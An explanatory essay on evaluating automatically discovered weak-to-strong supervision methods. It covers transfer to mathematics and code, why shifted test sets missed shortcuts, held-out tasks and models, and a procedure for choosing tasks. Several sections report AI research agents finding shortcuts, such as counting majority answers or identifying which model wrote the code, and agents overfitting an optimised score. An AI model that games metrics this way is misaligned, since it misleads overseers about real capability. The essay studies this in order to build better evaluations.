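With 5,000 items, the upper limit on the error is about 8.5 points for a 100-bit description and 26 points for a 1,000-bit one. The actual error is usually much smaller.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a related worry, that their agents would accumulate tricks that suited only one dataset, so they tracked the complexity of the agents' methods. Complexity rose with PGR early in the search, but later stayed nearly flat while PGR kept rising. This is some evidence that the methods didn't rely on memorised test items. It doesn't rule out methods that exploit a simple pattern found throughout the dataset, because such methods need not be complex.

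### Moving the agents' ideas to new tasks

The researchers took two ideas that the agents had found on chat preference and applied them to mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings for each new task but could not add or remove components. Anthropic gives the results in its summary:

| Idea | PGR on mathematics | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring idea | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Other idea | 0.75 | Failed and "made matters worse" |

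The first idea kept most of its advantage on mathematics and about half of its PGR on code. The second relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much less accurate on code. Two ideas are too few to estimate how often the agents' methods would transfer. Adjusting the settings on the new tasks may also have raised the scores, so a first attempt on another dataset would probably score somewhat lower.

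The production trial on Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise, but it doesn't show how the 0.97 method would do at that scale. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies the method used as the one based on Bayes' rule, which scored 0.78 on chat. The researchers suspect the result was weak because they had the base model choose between two replies in a single token, without reasoning first.

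Other automated searches have transferred better. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an AI agent for machine-learning research improved its own design, and the gains carried over when researchers compared several versions on benchmarks that had played no part in choosing them. Some of the largest gains were on a weather-forecasting benchmark, although the selection tasks included nothing of that kind. The search had used a varied set of tasks to choose between versions, while Wen, Qiu and colleagues' agents had only chat preference. This comparison can't show that variety made the difference, because the two projects searched for different things, but it fits Wen, Qiu and colleagues' advice to search on several datasets and domains at once.

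### Why the shifted test sets missed the shortcuts

Each task in the weak-to-strong testbed had a shifted (out-of-distribution) test set, such as the AIME competition problems for mathematics. Such a set should expose a method that has learned a quirk of the training data. But on mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the dataset often scored well on the shifted set too.

The shifted sets changed the problems but kept much of the procedure for turning problems into true-or-false questions. On the mathematics task, the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. This can also hold for AIME problems, as long as language models agree on an answer more often when they solve a problem than when they make mistakes. A method can then find many correct answers by counting how often each answer appears, without eliciting any judgement of the solutions.

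For code, the researchers used solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate. But the agents found they could group solutions by the model that wrote them, and that some groups contained more correct solutions than others.

Such a shortcut can still work on harder problems. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of solutions from two models, and 70% of one model's solutions are correct but only 30% of the other's. A classifier that labels every solution from the first model correct and every solution from the second incorrect is 70% accurate. If the shares on harder problems are 65% and 35%, the same classifier is 65% accurate. This small drop looks like good generalisation, although the classifier only identifies which model wrote the code and does not assess whether the code is correct.

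To remove this shortcut, the experimenter has to balance correct and incorrect solutions within each author, not only within each difficulty level as the researchers did. Balancing works only for patterns that someone has thought of. A new dataset from a different group, with different models and a different way of choosing solutions, is more likely to break patterns nobody has noticed. It may still share some of them, for instance if both groups use the most common answers from language models.

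### Holding out tasks and models

In 2023, Burns and colleagues protected their weak-to-strong results from this kind of selection. They acknowledge that they scored their methods against gold labels many times during development, but they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. According to their appendix, they tuned the settings only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language datasets.

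The held-out model matters because the question was whether weak supervision would work on stronger models than the ones at hand. A method tuned directly on GPT-4 might have suited only GPT-4. The appendix also identifies the eight datasets used for tuning, so readers can compare results on those with results on the other fourteen. The paper numbers the datasets instead of naming them, but the comparison doesn't require their names.

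The team also took its held-out tasks from public benchmarks and converted them to the same balanced format. Testing on these tasks could reveal settings that suited only the eight tuning datasets, but would not detect a method's reliance on balanced classes, because such a method would do well on all 22.

In a small experiment in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents wrote algorithms to process data on Quran recitations and tried to minimise an error score on a training set. The researchers told the agents that there was also a held-out set, and that memorising training examples would not help on it.

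| Run | Error on the training set | Error on the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, first run | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| Codex, first run | 0.0075 | 0.087 |
| Codex, second run | 0.045 | 0.588 |

The first Codex run had about a sixth of the first Claude run's error on the training set, but did slightly worse on the held-out set. The second Codex run matched Claude's on the training set and then failed badly on the held-out set, mostly because of errors about when to abstain. There are too few runs to tell much about which agent is better, but the optimised score did not predict how these runs would rank on the held-out set or which one would fail.

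*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tests optimisers, programs that automatically improve an AI agent's setup, in two phases. The optimiser first works on one set of tasks, then the researchers introduce another. One optimiser, GEPA, made strong gains in the first phase, but they transferred weakly or not at all. Developers could test an elicitation method the same way, by tuning it on ordinary GSM8K and then applying it unchanged to political statements or code.

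### A procedure for choosing tasks

1. **Write down the intended use and its likely difficulties.** Canavan and colleagues recommend datasets that capture the difficulties of the most important applications. Burns and colleagues similarly advise listing every assumption that may fail for future models, then changing those assumptions to see whether the results hold. The people who would use the method should help to write this list, because they may know of problems that its developers don't.

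2. **Find a task for each difficulty, with an easy version for comparison.** For a method meant to find deliberately flawed code, the plan might look like this:

| Expected difficulty | Test | Easy version |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code is rare | 1% of the training examples are flawed | Half are flawed |
| Comments falsely claim that code is safe | Reassuring comments added at random | The same code without comments |
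| Some code is impossible to judge | A file that the code depends on is missing | The complete code |
| All of these occur together | Rare flaws, misleading comments and missing files | Each difficulty alone |

The bottom row matters because a remedy for one difficulty may fail when another is present. For example, the rough labels used to rebalance a dataset could follow the reassuring comments.

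3. **Fix the list before running the method.** Decide which tasks are for development and which are held out, and hold out at least one model as well. Use several unrelated datasets for development, especially for an automated search. Write down the main metric and how to combine the tasks, so that nobody can choose the most flattering average later.

4. **Report every task tried.** Suppose a method has no effect at all, and its measured gain on each of 12 tasks has a standard error of 1.5 points. A paper that reports only the four best tasks would show an average gain of about 1.5 points. If a task has to go because its labels turn out to be faulty, the report should give the reason and the score. It should also state what the tasks leave out. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) does this for its own automated search, noting that its benchmarks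 are only proxies for behaviour in deployment. The researchers checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so they warn that their methods may have harmed others.

5. **Keep a final set that other people built.** Its builders should know the intended use but not the details of the method, and they should collect and label the data in their own way. The developers submit one finished method, including its rule for choosing settings, and receive one score. If they revise the method after seeing that score, the set becomes a development set and they need a new one for the next version.
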